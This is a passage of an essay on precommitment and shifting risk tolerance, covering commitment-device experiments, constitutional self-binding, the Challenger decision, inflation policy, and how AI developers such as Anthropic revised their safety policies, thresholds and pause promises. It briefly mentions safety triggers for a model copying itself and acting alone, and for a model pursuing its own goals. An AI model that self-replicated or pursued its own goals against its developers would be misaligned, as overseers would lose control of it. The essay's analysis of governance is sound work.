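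How Heimer and colleagues worded the question also changed what people did after the first bet. They asked another 160 people to state the most they would be willing to lose and to win in total, counting the bet they had just won or lost. These people had the same choice to stop or continue as before, but they left more room for gains than for losses, whether they had won or lost the first bet. Heimer and colleagues take this as a reason to judge people's welfare by their original plans.

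Shefrin similarly argues from research on self-control that a model with two systems of thought, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, fits people's behaviour better than a game between successive selves who all reason carefully. On this view, someone who chases losses may not have reached a new judgment about risk, whereas the later directors in the staged launch have, and would favour expansion however the question was worded.

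### Commitments that fail

An agent that knows it needs a commitment device may still choose one that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. A bank offered half of them a savings account that required regular deposits, and 27% of those who received the offer opened one. Customers chose their own penalty for missing deposits, and the money would go to charity.

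By the date people had set for reaching their savings goals, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, or about three days' wages. But 55% of the customers defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the customer opened the account. John doubts that bad luck explains this, because most customers either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. She thinks it more likely that the penalties were too small to overcome the customers' present bias.

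People who showed both present bias and an awareness of temptation were less likely to open the account. Those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the idea that partly naive people are the most likely to choose a commitment device that fails to bind them.

A board could make the same mistake. Suppose today's board expects its successors to weight losses 1.3 times as heavily as gains. Expansion would then be worth 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 to them, so a penalty of 3 looks large enough to prevent it. But the later board weights losses and gains equally and values expansion at 4, so it expands and pays the penalty. Judged by today's preferences, the company ends up with −8, worse than the −5 it would have got without the penalty.

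A commitment scheme can help on average even if most people who sign up lose money. John describes an earlier scheme in which Filipino smokers put savings into an account and forfeited them if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos. Some may still have benefited from trying, for example by smoking less.

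Signing up for a commitment may not even show that someone foresees a problem. In an experiment with 1,248 participants, reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that penalised them for missing a target for gym visits. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. A tendency to skip the gym could explain the first choice but hardly the second. The contracts did increase exercise, but people's willingness to sign had little to do with how inconsistent they were, or thought they were.

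Making people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. John's results suggest that people who understand their own weakness may see that a particular contract will not restrain them, which would explain the drop. Economists who treat any demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication could therefore be mistaking naivety for sophistication in some cases.

### From students and traders to boards

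None of these experiments tested a board or a government, and the stakes were mostly small. A typical tree in York was worth less than £9 to someone who cared only about the average payoff, and the coin bets were for 50 cents. But small stakes alone cannot explain why people abandon their plans, because the brokerage's customers did so while trading with their own money and borrowing heavily.

Experiments on impatience may also understate how strongly a certain, immediate reward would tempt people. Experimenters often pay people for only one of their choices, picked at random, so an immediate reward is uncertain when they choose it. Reddinger (2025) found much greater present bias when an immediate consequence was certain than when it was uncertain.

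If Hey and Lotito are right that time to prepare helps people to be resolute, boards could be better than gamblers at keeping to their plans, because they usually have more time to think. Hey and Lotito did not test that explanation, but suggested varying the preparation time as a next step.

A more basic difference is that a student who gambles for £50 as planned resists at most a brief preference, not a lasting change in how they weigh losses. The proportions of naive, resolute and sophisticated participants in York or Rome are therefore a poor guide to how many boards would hold back.

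The result on limits that people can override is more relevant to boards, because a policy that a board can later repeal is a limit of this kind. These experiments cannot show whether boards would override their limits as often as the gamblers did, because a board needs a majority to do so, while a gambler can do it alone and at once.

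## Can an institution be resolute?

An institution can outlast everyone who works for it. When the later board meets in the staged launch, the company has the same name, contracts and debts, but some of the directors may be new. It is then unclear who the "later self" is, and whether any of the directors has a resolution to keep.

Suppose the board has five directors and decides by majority. Three count losses three times and two count them once, so the board launches without a lock and plans never to expand. One of the three then retires, and her successor counts losses once. The board now favours expansion by three votes to two. The company's risk tolerance has risen as much as in the original example, although no director has changed their mind. The three who vote for expansion aren't breaking a resolution, because two of them opposed the plan from the start and the third wasn't on the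 board when it was made.

To be resolute, these directors would have to give up something they want for a plan that other people made. Like Thoma's farmer, they never agreed to the arrangement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may be unable to avoid inconsistency if it changes so much that it has no lasting large-scale concerns. On this view, a company has a later self if its successive boards serve a common aim, even when their members change.

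Changes of ownership raise a further problem for the mutual-benefit condition. Suppose an investor buys the company after the limited launch for 3, its value if it never expands. The company gained that 3 from the plan, but the seller has collected it. The investor is no better off than if the company had never launched, since she would then have kept her money, and she gains 4 from expansion if she counts losses once. The condition holds for the company as a legal entity but fails for the person who now controls it.

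Competitors can change what a company's plan is worth. Suppose a rival will take business worth 9 from the company unless it expands. By the original board's values, holding back is now worth 3 − 9 = −6, while expanding is still worth −5. The original board would expand too, so a later board that expands has not abandoned its predecessors' values.

### Do constitutions bind the people who make them?

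The usual example of an institution that binds itself is a constitution. Spinoza compared kings who instruct their judges to show no favour to anyone, even the king, to Ulysses. Jon Elster once took a similar view of modern democracies, and gave independent central banks and periodic elections as examples of precommitment. In *Ulises revisitado*, he criticises himself for having taken the comparison too seriously. He now thinks it can be very misleading to treat a group as a large individual. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to restrain themselves, only others, and considers it exaggerated but closer to the truth.

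One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly's constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it asked for them. The king had no part in imposing this limit.

Even a rule that applies to everyone may be meant to bind someone else. Elster imagines that 51% of a constituent assembly want to protect property but fear that they will soon be a minority. They use their majority to write property rights into the constitution and to require a 67% vote to remove them. The three cautious directors could do the same by requiring four votes for any expansion. This rule would hardly restrict the three of them, but it would bind their two colleagues and a future director they don't yet know.

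Elster adds that an individual can hand control to an outside institution, but that a society can hand it only to international bodies with powers of enforcement. A company is better placed than a country because it can bind itself through courts, regulators and lenders.

He does find some real cases of self-binding. In 1989–90, for example, Hungary's constituent assembly set up a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's laws. But he sets aside lasting changes of desire, such as those of Parfit's young Russian, because he thinks they have no counterpart in constitutional precommitment.

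One of his own examples comes close. Constitution-makers elected by a few voters may expect the vote to spread, and may try to constrain the new majorities. They foresee a lasting change in what the majority will want, but the change comes from new voters, so the constitution-makers are binding other people. In a company, a lock binds the people who adopted it if the same five directors come to count losses differently, but it binds their successors if new directors replace them, although the votes may be the same in both cases.

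### What entitles one majority to bind the next?

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to constitutional limits that judges enforce against elected legislatures. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out Waldron's argument that such limits are unlike Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses has good reason to trust his judgment before the song over his judgment during it. But when a later legislature disagrees with the founders, people have just come to hold different views, and the earlier majority has no better claim to speak for the community. Ulysses also gives his crew exact orders, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles and so use their own judgment. Waldron accepts that legislatures sometimes panic, but thinks a compulsory delay would deal with this and leave the majority in charge.

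Waldron also objects on moral grounds, according to *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of his book on the subject. He thinks people have a right to share in decisions that affect them, and that handing those decisions to judges shows too little respect for citizens who reasonably disagree. The objection holds even if moral questions have right answers, because people have no agreed method for finding them.

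Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. According to Kis, Holmes answers that people can't decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure, so founders who make the procedure hard to change enable later generations to act. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure isn't precommitment, because it isn't meant to rule out any particular decision.

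Kis offers the best reply to Waldron. He argues that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and that people can often judge which these are without agreeing on the decisions themselves. For example, one voter among millions has little reason to study an issue, while a representative has the time, the staff and a real chance of affecting the result. A community can therefore bind itself to the better procedure, and so exclude decisions a worse one would allow, without supposing that anyone will become irrational. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected assemblies, which Waldron supports, because representatives are a small minority who use their own judgment.

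Waldron's answer to such arguments is that people disagree about who reasons best as well as about what is right, so they may be unable to agree on which procedure is better. This answer is weaker when the question is factual. Both boards could agree that engineers with access to test results will estimate the chance of loss better than directors at the end of a long meeting. But if the boards agree that the chance is 2% and differ only in how heavily they weigh the loss, there may be no mistake for a better procedure to correct.

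Waldron's moral objection is also weaker for a company than for a democracy, because directors hold their seats to serve others and have no citizen's right to an equal say. If part of the loss of 300 would fall on people outside the company, a lock may protect them even though they never had a vote.

### Why an institution may come to accept more risk

An institution's risk tolerance can also rise while its members stay the same. The best-known account of how this can happen concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

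The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, came to accept damage to these rings, though the design allowed for none. When engineers found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. As later flights brought more damage, they repeated these steps and widened the range they would accept. The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

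Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved followed NASA's procedures and believed that each review had shown the joint to be safe enough, so they were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

The engineers therefore thought they were learning, but they drew the wrong lesson. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found O-ring damage on all four flights launched with the joints below 65°F, and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The same record could have made NASA more cautious. The engineers still cared about the crew as much as before, but they had begun to compare new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

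A run of successes is usually weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company expands in many similar stages, and its board thinks the chance of a serious loss at each stage is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, so it estimates the chance at 2%. After ten stages without a loss, the estimate should fall only to about 1.9%. A board that gives losses three times their normal weight would need the estimate to fall to about 1.1% before it was willing to expand, which would take 139 stages without a loss. If the board is willing after ten, it has either misread the evidence or begun to weigh losses differently.

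Money already spent can have a similar effect. Suppose the gain of 10 from expansion is 19 minus preparation costs of 9. Once the company has paid the 9, going ahead brings 19 against a risk weighted at 18, so even the original board would favour it, though its values and information haven't changed. But preparation and expansion together still have a net value of −8, so a sophisticated board treats the vote on preparation as the one that decides expansion. The later board would count the 9 twice if it also argued that stopping would waste that money.

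Growing dependence on a product works the same way. If customers have rebuilt their work around it, refusing to expand may harm them, and the original board might agree that this harm matters. But directors may also come to see the income as normal and treat anything less as a loss, even though their predecessors managed without it.

| Pressure to accept more risk | Today's board would agree if | The later board's preferences have changed if |
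|---|---|---|
| Past stages without disaster | The record is long enough, and the stages similar enough, to lower a careful estimate of the risk | It accepts a risk it once refused, although its estimate is the same |
| Money already spent | Less remains to be paid | It wants to justify the spending |
| Dependence on the product | Stopping would now do real harm | It treats its current income as the least it can accept |

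### The inflation promise

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government can fail to carry out its best plan even if it is well informed, wants what is good for the public and never changes its values. Economists have studied this kind of institutional inconsistency more closely than any other.

Their main example is inflation, and a simple version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year, based on the inflation they expect, e. The government then chooses the actual inflation, x. If prices rise faster than people expected, wages lag behind and firms hire more workers. The government values the result at

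4(x − e) − x²/2

where the first part is the benefit of extra employment and the second is the harm from inflation. Once wages are fixed, another point of inflation adds 4 in employment and costs x in harm. The government therefore does best with inflation of 4%, whatever people expected.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
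| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | 8 |
| People expect the government to inflate, and it does | 4% | 4% | −8 |
| People expect it to inflate, but it holds back | 4% | 0% | −16 |

The government would like to promise zero inflation and be believed. But people can work out what it will do once they have set their wages, so they expect 4%. The country gets 4% inflation without any extra employment, and the government ends up with a payoff of −8 when it could have had 0.

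The government's values are the same before and after the wage agreements, but its incentive changes because low inflation can no longer influence wages that people have already set. In the staged launch, by contrast, the two boards have different values. Today's board also wants the restraint itself, whereas the government mainly wants people to expect restraint, which makes it more like Gauthier's farmer, who needs his neighbour's trust.

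In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build there anyway, protecting them becomes worth the cost. People foresee this and build, so the plan fails.

### Delegation and reputation

A government that foresees its own behaviour can give control of inflation to an independent central bank. This is a sophisticated remedy, because the government takes its future incentives as given and gives up the choice. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker gives the harm from inflation four times the weight the government does, the banker's best choice is 1% inflation. People then expect 1%, and the government gets −0.5 by its own measure instead of −8. But such a banker will also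 do less to relieve a recession than the government would like.

A board could similarly give a standing committee a veto over expansion and appoint members who will keep counting losses three times over. Unlike the lock, the committee could still allow expansion if tests showed it was safe enough.

But delegates have aims of their own. Elster describes a company that wants its workers to believe it will dismiss the newest first if business is bad. The workers doubt this, because in a crisis the company would rather keep its most productive staff. A union can make the promise credible by enforcing it, but the union will also push for higher wages. Delegation also fails if the institution can easily take the power back, for example if a board can abolish the committee or replace its members.

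A government can also keep inflation low to protect its reputation. If it breaks a promise that people believe, it gains 8 this year, but people will then expect 4% inflation next year, and it will get −8 instead of 0. If it counts next year's results at 90% of this year's, the loss counts as 7.2, which is less than the gain of 8, so it still breaks the promise. If people would distrust it for two years, the loss is 7.2 + 6.48 = 13.68, so it keeps its word.

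A government that keeps a promise of low inflation to protect its reputation comes close to being resolute, since it turns down an option that would be best if the year stood alone. But a sophisticated government would do the same, because keeping the promise serves its interests from now on. In what it knows is its last year, a sophisticated government has no reputation to protect and will inflate, whereas a resolute one would keep to its plan. If everyone knows in advance which year will be the last, a sophisticated government may also have no reason to keep its promise the year before, and so on back to the first year, just as the filmgoer gives in on the first Saturday.

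Reputation is even less dependable in the staged launch, where the decision to expand may come only once. The later board will decline to expand only if breaking its word would cost the company more than 4. Customers might impose such a cost, but investors who count losses once may reward the company for expanding.

### What could do the work of resolve

McClennen thinks enforcement is only a second-best solution, because it uses resources, requires surveillance and seldom secures full compliance. He would rather have people accept rules voluntarily, and he explains what this means using John Rawls's distinction between maxims and the rules of a practice. A maxim sums up past experience, and anyone may depart from it when another action would serve its purpose better. The rules of a practice remove that freedom. Members can argue for changing them, but only through an agreed process, and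 until the rules change they don't decide each case on its merits. An institution would come close to being resolute if its members treated an inherited plan as a practice in this sense. Several features of organisations might encourage this.

A founding purpose gives successive boards a common standard, even if none of the original directors remain. It also gives new directors a reason to keep a plan they had no part in making, since they joined to serve that purpose. But a purpose broad enough to last is usually too vague to settle a particular dispute. A company founded to "bring safe products to as many people as possible" could count losses once or three times over and claim to be faithful to its founders either way. The people now in office must interpret the words, as Waldron's judges must.

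Stable membership keeps the people who made a plan in charge of carrying it out. They remember why they adopted it, and they can't say that someone else made the promise. But their standards can shift together, as happened with the engineers working on the shuttle's joints. Newcomers might have noticed how far the standard had moved, because they would not have been there to agree to each change.

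Procedures can also make a plan hard to reopen, much as Holton's resolutions discourage a person from reconsidering. Elster identifies delays and supermajorities as the main constitutional devices for this. In Norway, for example, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it. A delay gives a passing enthusiasm time to fade, but directors whose values have changed permanently will still want to expand when the delay ends.

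A supermajority rule is more selective. Suppose expansion needs the votes of four of the five directors. After the first cautious director retires, only three want to expand, so the plan stays in place. If tests then show that the risk is low enough, even the cautious directors will vote to expand. The rule therefore allows a change based on evidence everyone accepts, but blocks one based on the newcomers' values. This protection lasts only until a second cautious director leaves.

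Members can also obey such a procedure and still defeat its purpose. According to Elster, India's parliament has regularly responded to supreme court rulings against its laws by amending the constitution, which the constitution allows. He also notes that the German and Romanian constitutions each have an article listing the parts that nobody may amend, and that neither article lists itself. A company or an AI developer that publishes a safety policy can leave the same gap. If expansion needs four votes but changing the voting rule needs only three, the three directors who want to expand can change the rule first.

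## How have AI developers treated their own earlier plans?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to settle in advance what it would do as its models became more dangerous. It has published nine versions of the policy. On 2 December 2026, it listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current. It also publishes what it changed and why, so outsiders can compare its plans with its later choices.

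### The promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models advanced faster than precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the promise in general terms, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

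In the staged launch, this would be a plan to launch now and expand later only if that proved safe enough by the original board's standards. The plan allowed for new information, but Anthropic's board could also amend the plan itself.

Anthropic's board revised the company's earlier plans three times before 2026, for reasons given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 the company began testing its models every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and act alone as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing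 a model.

After the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted several lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its own compliance better.

Most of these changes look like responses to experience. Anthropic might well have agreed to them in 2023, since it had chosen the trigger for self-copying partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The change about insiders is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the main dangers at that level did not come from stolen models, but it was deciding how strict a standard it would have to meet.

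### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But the company was finding it harder and harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

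Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it presented as keeping what had worked and improving the rest (Anthropic 2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update yet. The new version separates two sets of precautions. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more demanding precautions for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

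Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the conditions under which the company still promises to delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had such an appendix, but the table below uses the terms of version 3.4, where a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The last row covers the case the appendix leaves out.

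| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
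| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them is careless | Nothing about delay |

The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop in the last case too, if its own safeguards were inadequate. The new policy allows it to stop but does not require it to. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

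The new policy also makes it harder to go ahead on the grounds that others are just as dangerous. If such an argument plays a major role in a report, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. But the board can amend the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust. Formally, the board could therefore remove the trust's veto before approving such a report, much as the three directors in the staged launch could change the voting rule before they voted to expand. The trust's power over board seats may discourage this.

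### Broken promise or planned flexibility?

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite expects some readers to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee says Anthropic was never bound in this way, because it could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that people could easily get the opposite impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

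In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one critic recalls being told by Anthropic's staff that the company would revise the policy as it learned what worked, not that it would keep the policy only if its competitors had one too. The critic argues that if this had been the condition all along, Anthropic could have written it into the policy.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth much. Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy has no checkpoint a model must pass before release, and worries that the company will lose the practical ability to pause because nothing now requires it to keep that ability.

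Both sides could be right, because one describes what Anthropic was allowed to do and the other describes what it led people to expect. Those expectations were useful to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one such practice, Anthropic resembles Gauthier's farmer, who needs his neighbour to believe that he will return the help. Anthropic kept the staff and the goodwill after it withdrew the promise.

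The rewrite can also look like a justified response to evidence. A rival's behaviour is a fact about the world, and in the staged launch even the original board would expand if a rival were going to take enough of its business. Perhaps the Anthropic of 2023 would have written the new policy if it had known how close the competition would be. However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed the plan because of a forecast made by the people who would otherwise have had to stop.

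Someone who thinks the 2023 plan was naive can accept most of this. On that reading, Anthropic made a promise without considering its competitors and assumed that its later leaders would keep it. By the time those leaders might have had to, they no longer thought that stopping alone was a good idea. The earlier warnings about other developers are evidence against this reading because they show that Anthropic had at least considered that competitors might matter, though they don't show that it expected to rely on those warnings.

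### A model held back, then released

Anthropic has also done something like the staged launch. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) lists among the company's reversals that it withheld its most powerful model, called for the industry to slow down, and then "released that model anyway". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes new safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If these reduced the risk enough, the release was acceptable even by Anthropic's earlier, more cautious standards. The two accounts differ over whether Anthropic in April would have considered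 the June safeguards sufficient.

### A threshold that is hard to define

The promises in the appendix matter only if Anthropic can tell when a model is highly capable. Under the current definition, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

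Anthropic has revised the second test twice since February. In April it explained that it meant double the rate of progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. That is harder to meet, because doubling research work does not necessarily double the results. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next.

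Both revisions made the threshold harder to reach as the company was approaching it, which may look suspicious. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the second revision took effect, though most of the researchers involved thought it probably had not.

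Anthropic then stated, in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This counts against the idea that it was trying to avoid the threshold, because it could have waited to decide based on the results of current models, and it did not consider its newest one, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

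Meeting the threshold would require Anthropic to delay only if one of the first two situations in the appendix also applied. The company plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development, use AI to search them for signs of trouble, and submit its risk reports to outside review.

In an earlier version of the filing, from 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. This affects any plan to act at a threshold, because a company can be fully resolved to act and still act too late.

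### Goals in place of commitments

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic says that it will grade itself against these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It may change them, but promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to carry it out. The roadmap's change log and *Previous goals*, an archive of the original wording, show what happened to the first goals.

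| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Study how its work would run under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| Check systematically that it trains Claude in line with the published principles for its behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |

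Anthropic postponed the security study, explaining that it wanted the same people to work on a broader security effort, which it expected to do more good. The company met the new date in most respects.

Anthropic's decision to retire the goal can be read favourably or unfavourably. It had promised to review a sample of its training data, and it stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that its existing checks had missed, which is a sensible reason to drop a procedure. But it also tested its arguments about Claude's behaviour less thoroughly than it had intended, and it withdrew the goal 18 days after the target date. It promised to publish more about its thinking later.

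On 19 October Anthropic added a goal about the pace of AI development. It thinks AI that automates research could make progress too fast for governments and safety measures to keep up. The goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how policymakers could address this or an explanation of why the company decided not to make one. The goal does not limit Anthropic's own pace, and it is very hard to fail, since an explanation for dropping the proposal would meet it.

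### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company had decided to require a higher standard for the next generation than it had then reached, and no incident had prompted the decision.

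Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported a pause and wrote that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

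Supporters can see the pause as Anthropic keeping to its plan, since the company had said it would consider pausing even where its policy did not require it. The policy probably did not require this delay. Amodei's remark that rivals are only months apart makes it hard to claim a clear lead, and the company did not cite strong safety measures at every competitor.

The delay also looks like a response to evidence. In its roadmap, Anthropic had judged early 2027 the earliest plausible date for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, and expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. It announced that it had met the threshold in November 2026. Its target date for close monitoring of its own AI development was still over a month away, and its main security goal was not due until July 2027. If capabilities were arriving ahead of schedule, waiting gave the company more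 time to put its precautions in place. On this reading, the schedule was too optimistic, and the company corrected it before any harm occurred.

Amodei proposes that the law should make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try waiting only 14 days. Earlier in November, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters against AI that builds its own successors, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

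Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence by staying in front, and that even its best practices are still inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but maintains that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

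The delay shows that a developer can become more cautious as its models improve. It is weaker evidence of resolve, because Anthropic's leaders wanted the delay when they chose it, and the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. January may be a harder test. If the model still falls short of the new standard and a competitor has just released a better model, the same leaders may be tempted to lower the standard, and they alone judge whether the company has met it.

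### What other developers wrote about their competitors

OpenAI had made its precautions depend on other developers' actions before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only if it had rigorously confirmed the facts, judged that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledged the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the competitor.

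Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the precautions in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations took similar steps, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. The framework included no test for deciding when others had fallen short.

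A developer that writes such a clause is being sophisticated about its own future, but it does not precommit. It predicts that it will not hold back alone and says so publicly in advance. This is more honest than making a promise it expects to break, and it gives competitors, regulators and recruits a more accurate idea of what to expect. However, the developer also gives up the benefits that a believable promise would have brought.

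The wording of a clause affects how far standards can fall. OpenAI's clause would let it weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor, but only if they stayed stronger than the competitor's. If safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI was at 9 when a competitor released a similar system at 5, OpenAI could drop to 6 but not to 5. It could therefore never be the first to reach a given level. If two developers with equally strong safeguards both had this clause, and no third developer was less careful, neither could use it. Google DeepMind's wording did not require its safeguards to stay stronger than a competitor's.

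A clause of this kind may express what the earlier self wanted, since even a careful developer may not want to fall behind a careless one. The danger is that the later self decides whether the condition holds. A company that has become more willing to take risks may also be quicker to judge its competitors reckless, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the company or its competitors had changed.

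### What the law requires when a developer changes its framework

Several American states now restrict how quietly a developer can change its plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying with the framework.

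SB 53 does not prevent a developer from weakening its plan. A company could remove a condition for stopping, explain that its competitors had left it no choice, and still comply. Anthropic's own policy is stricter in one respect, because the company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. But that policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so it can change the better-known policy without changing the framework that the law covers.

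New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish their frameworks and any material changes to them. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

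Anthropic supported the state laws on transparency, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. Audits go further than transparency because they let outsiders see more than a developer chooses to publish. Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its own framework may catch it quietly ignoring its plan, but they would have less to object to if the company had rewritten the plan first.

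## Which model fits an institution that expects to accept more risk?

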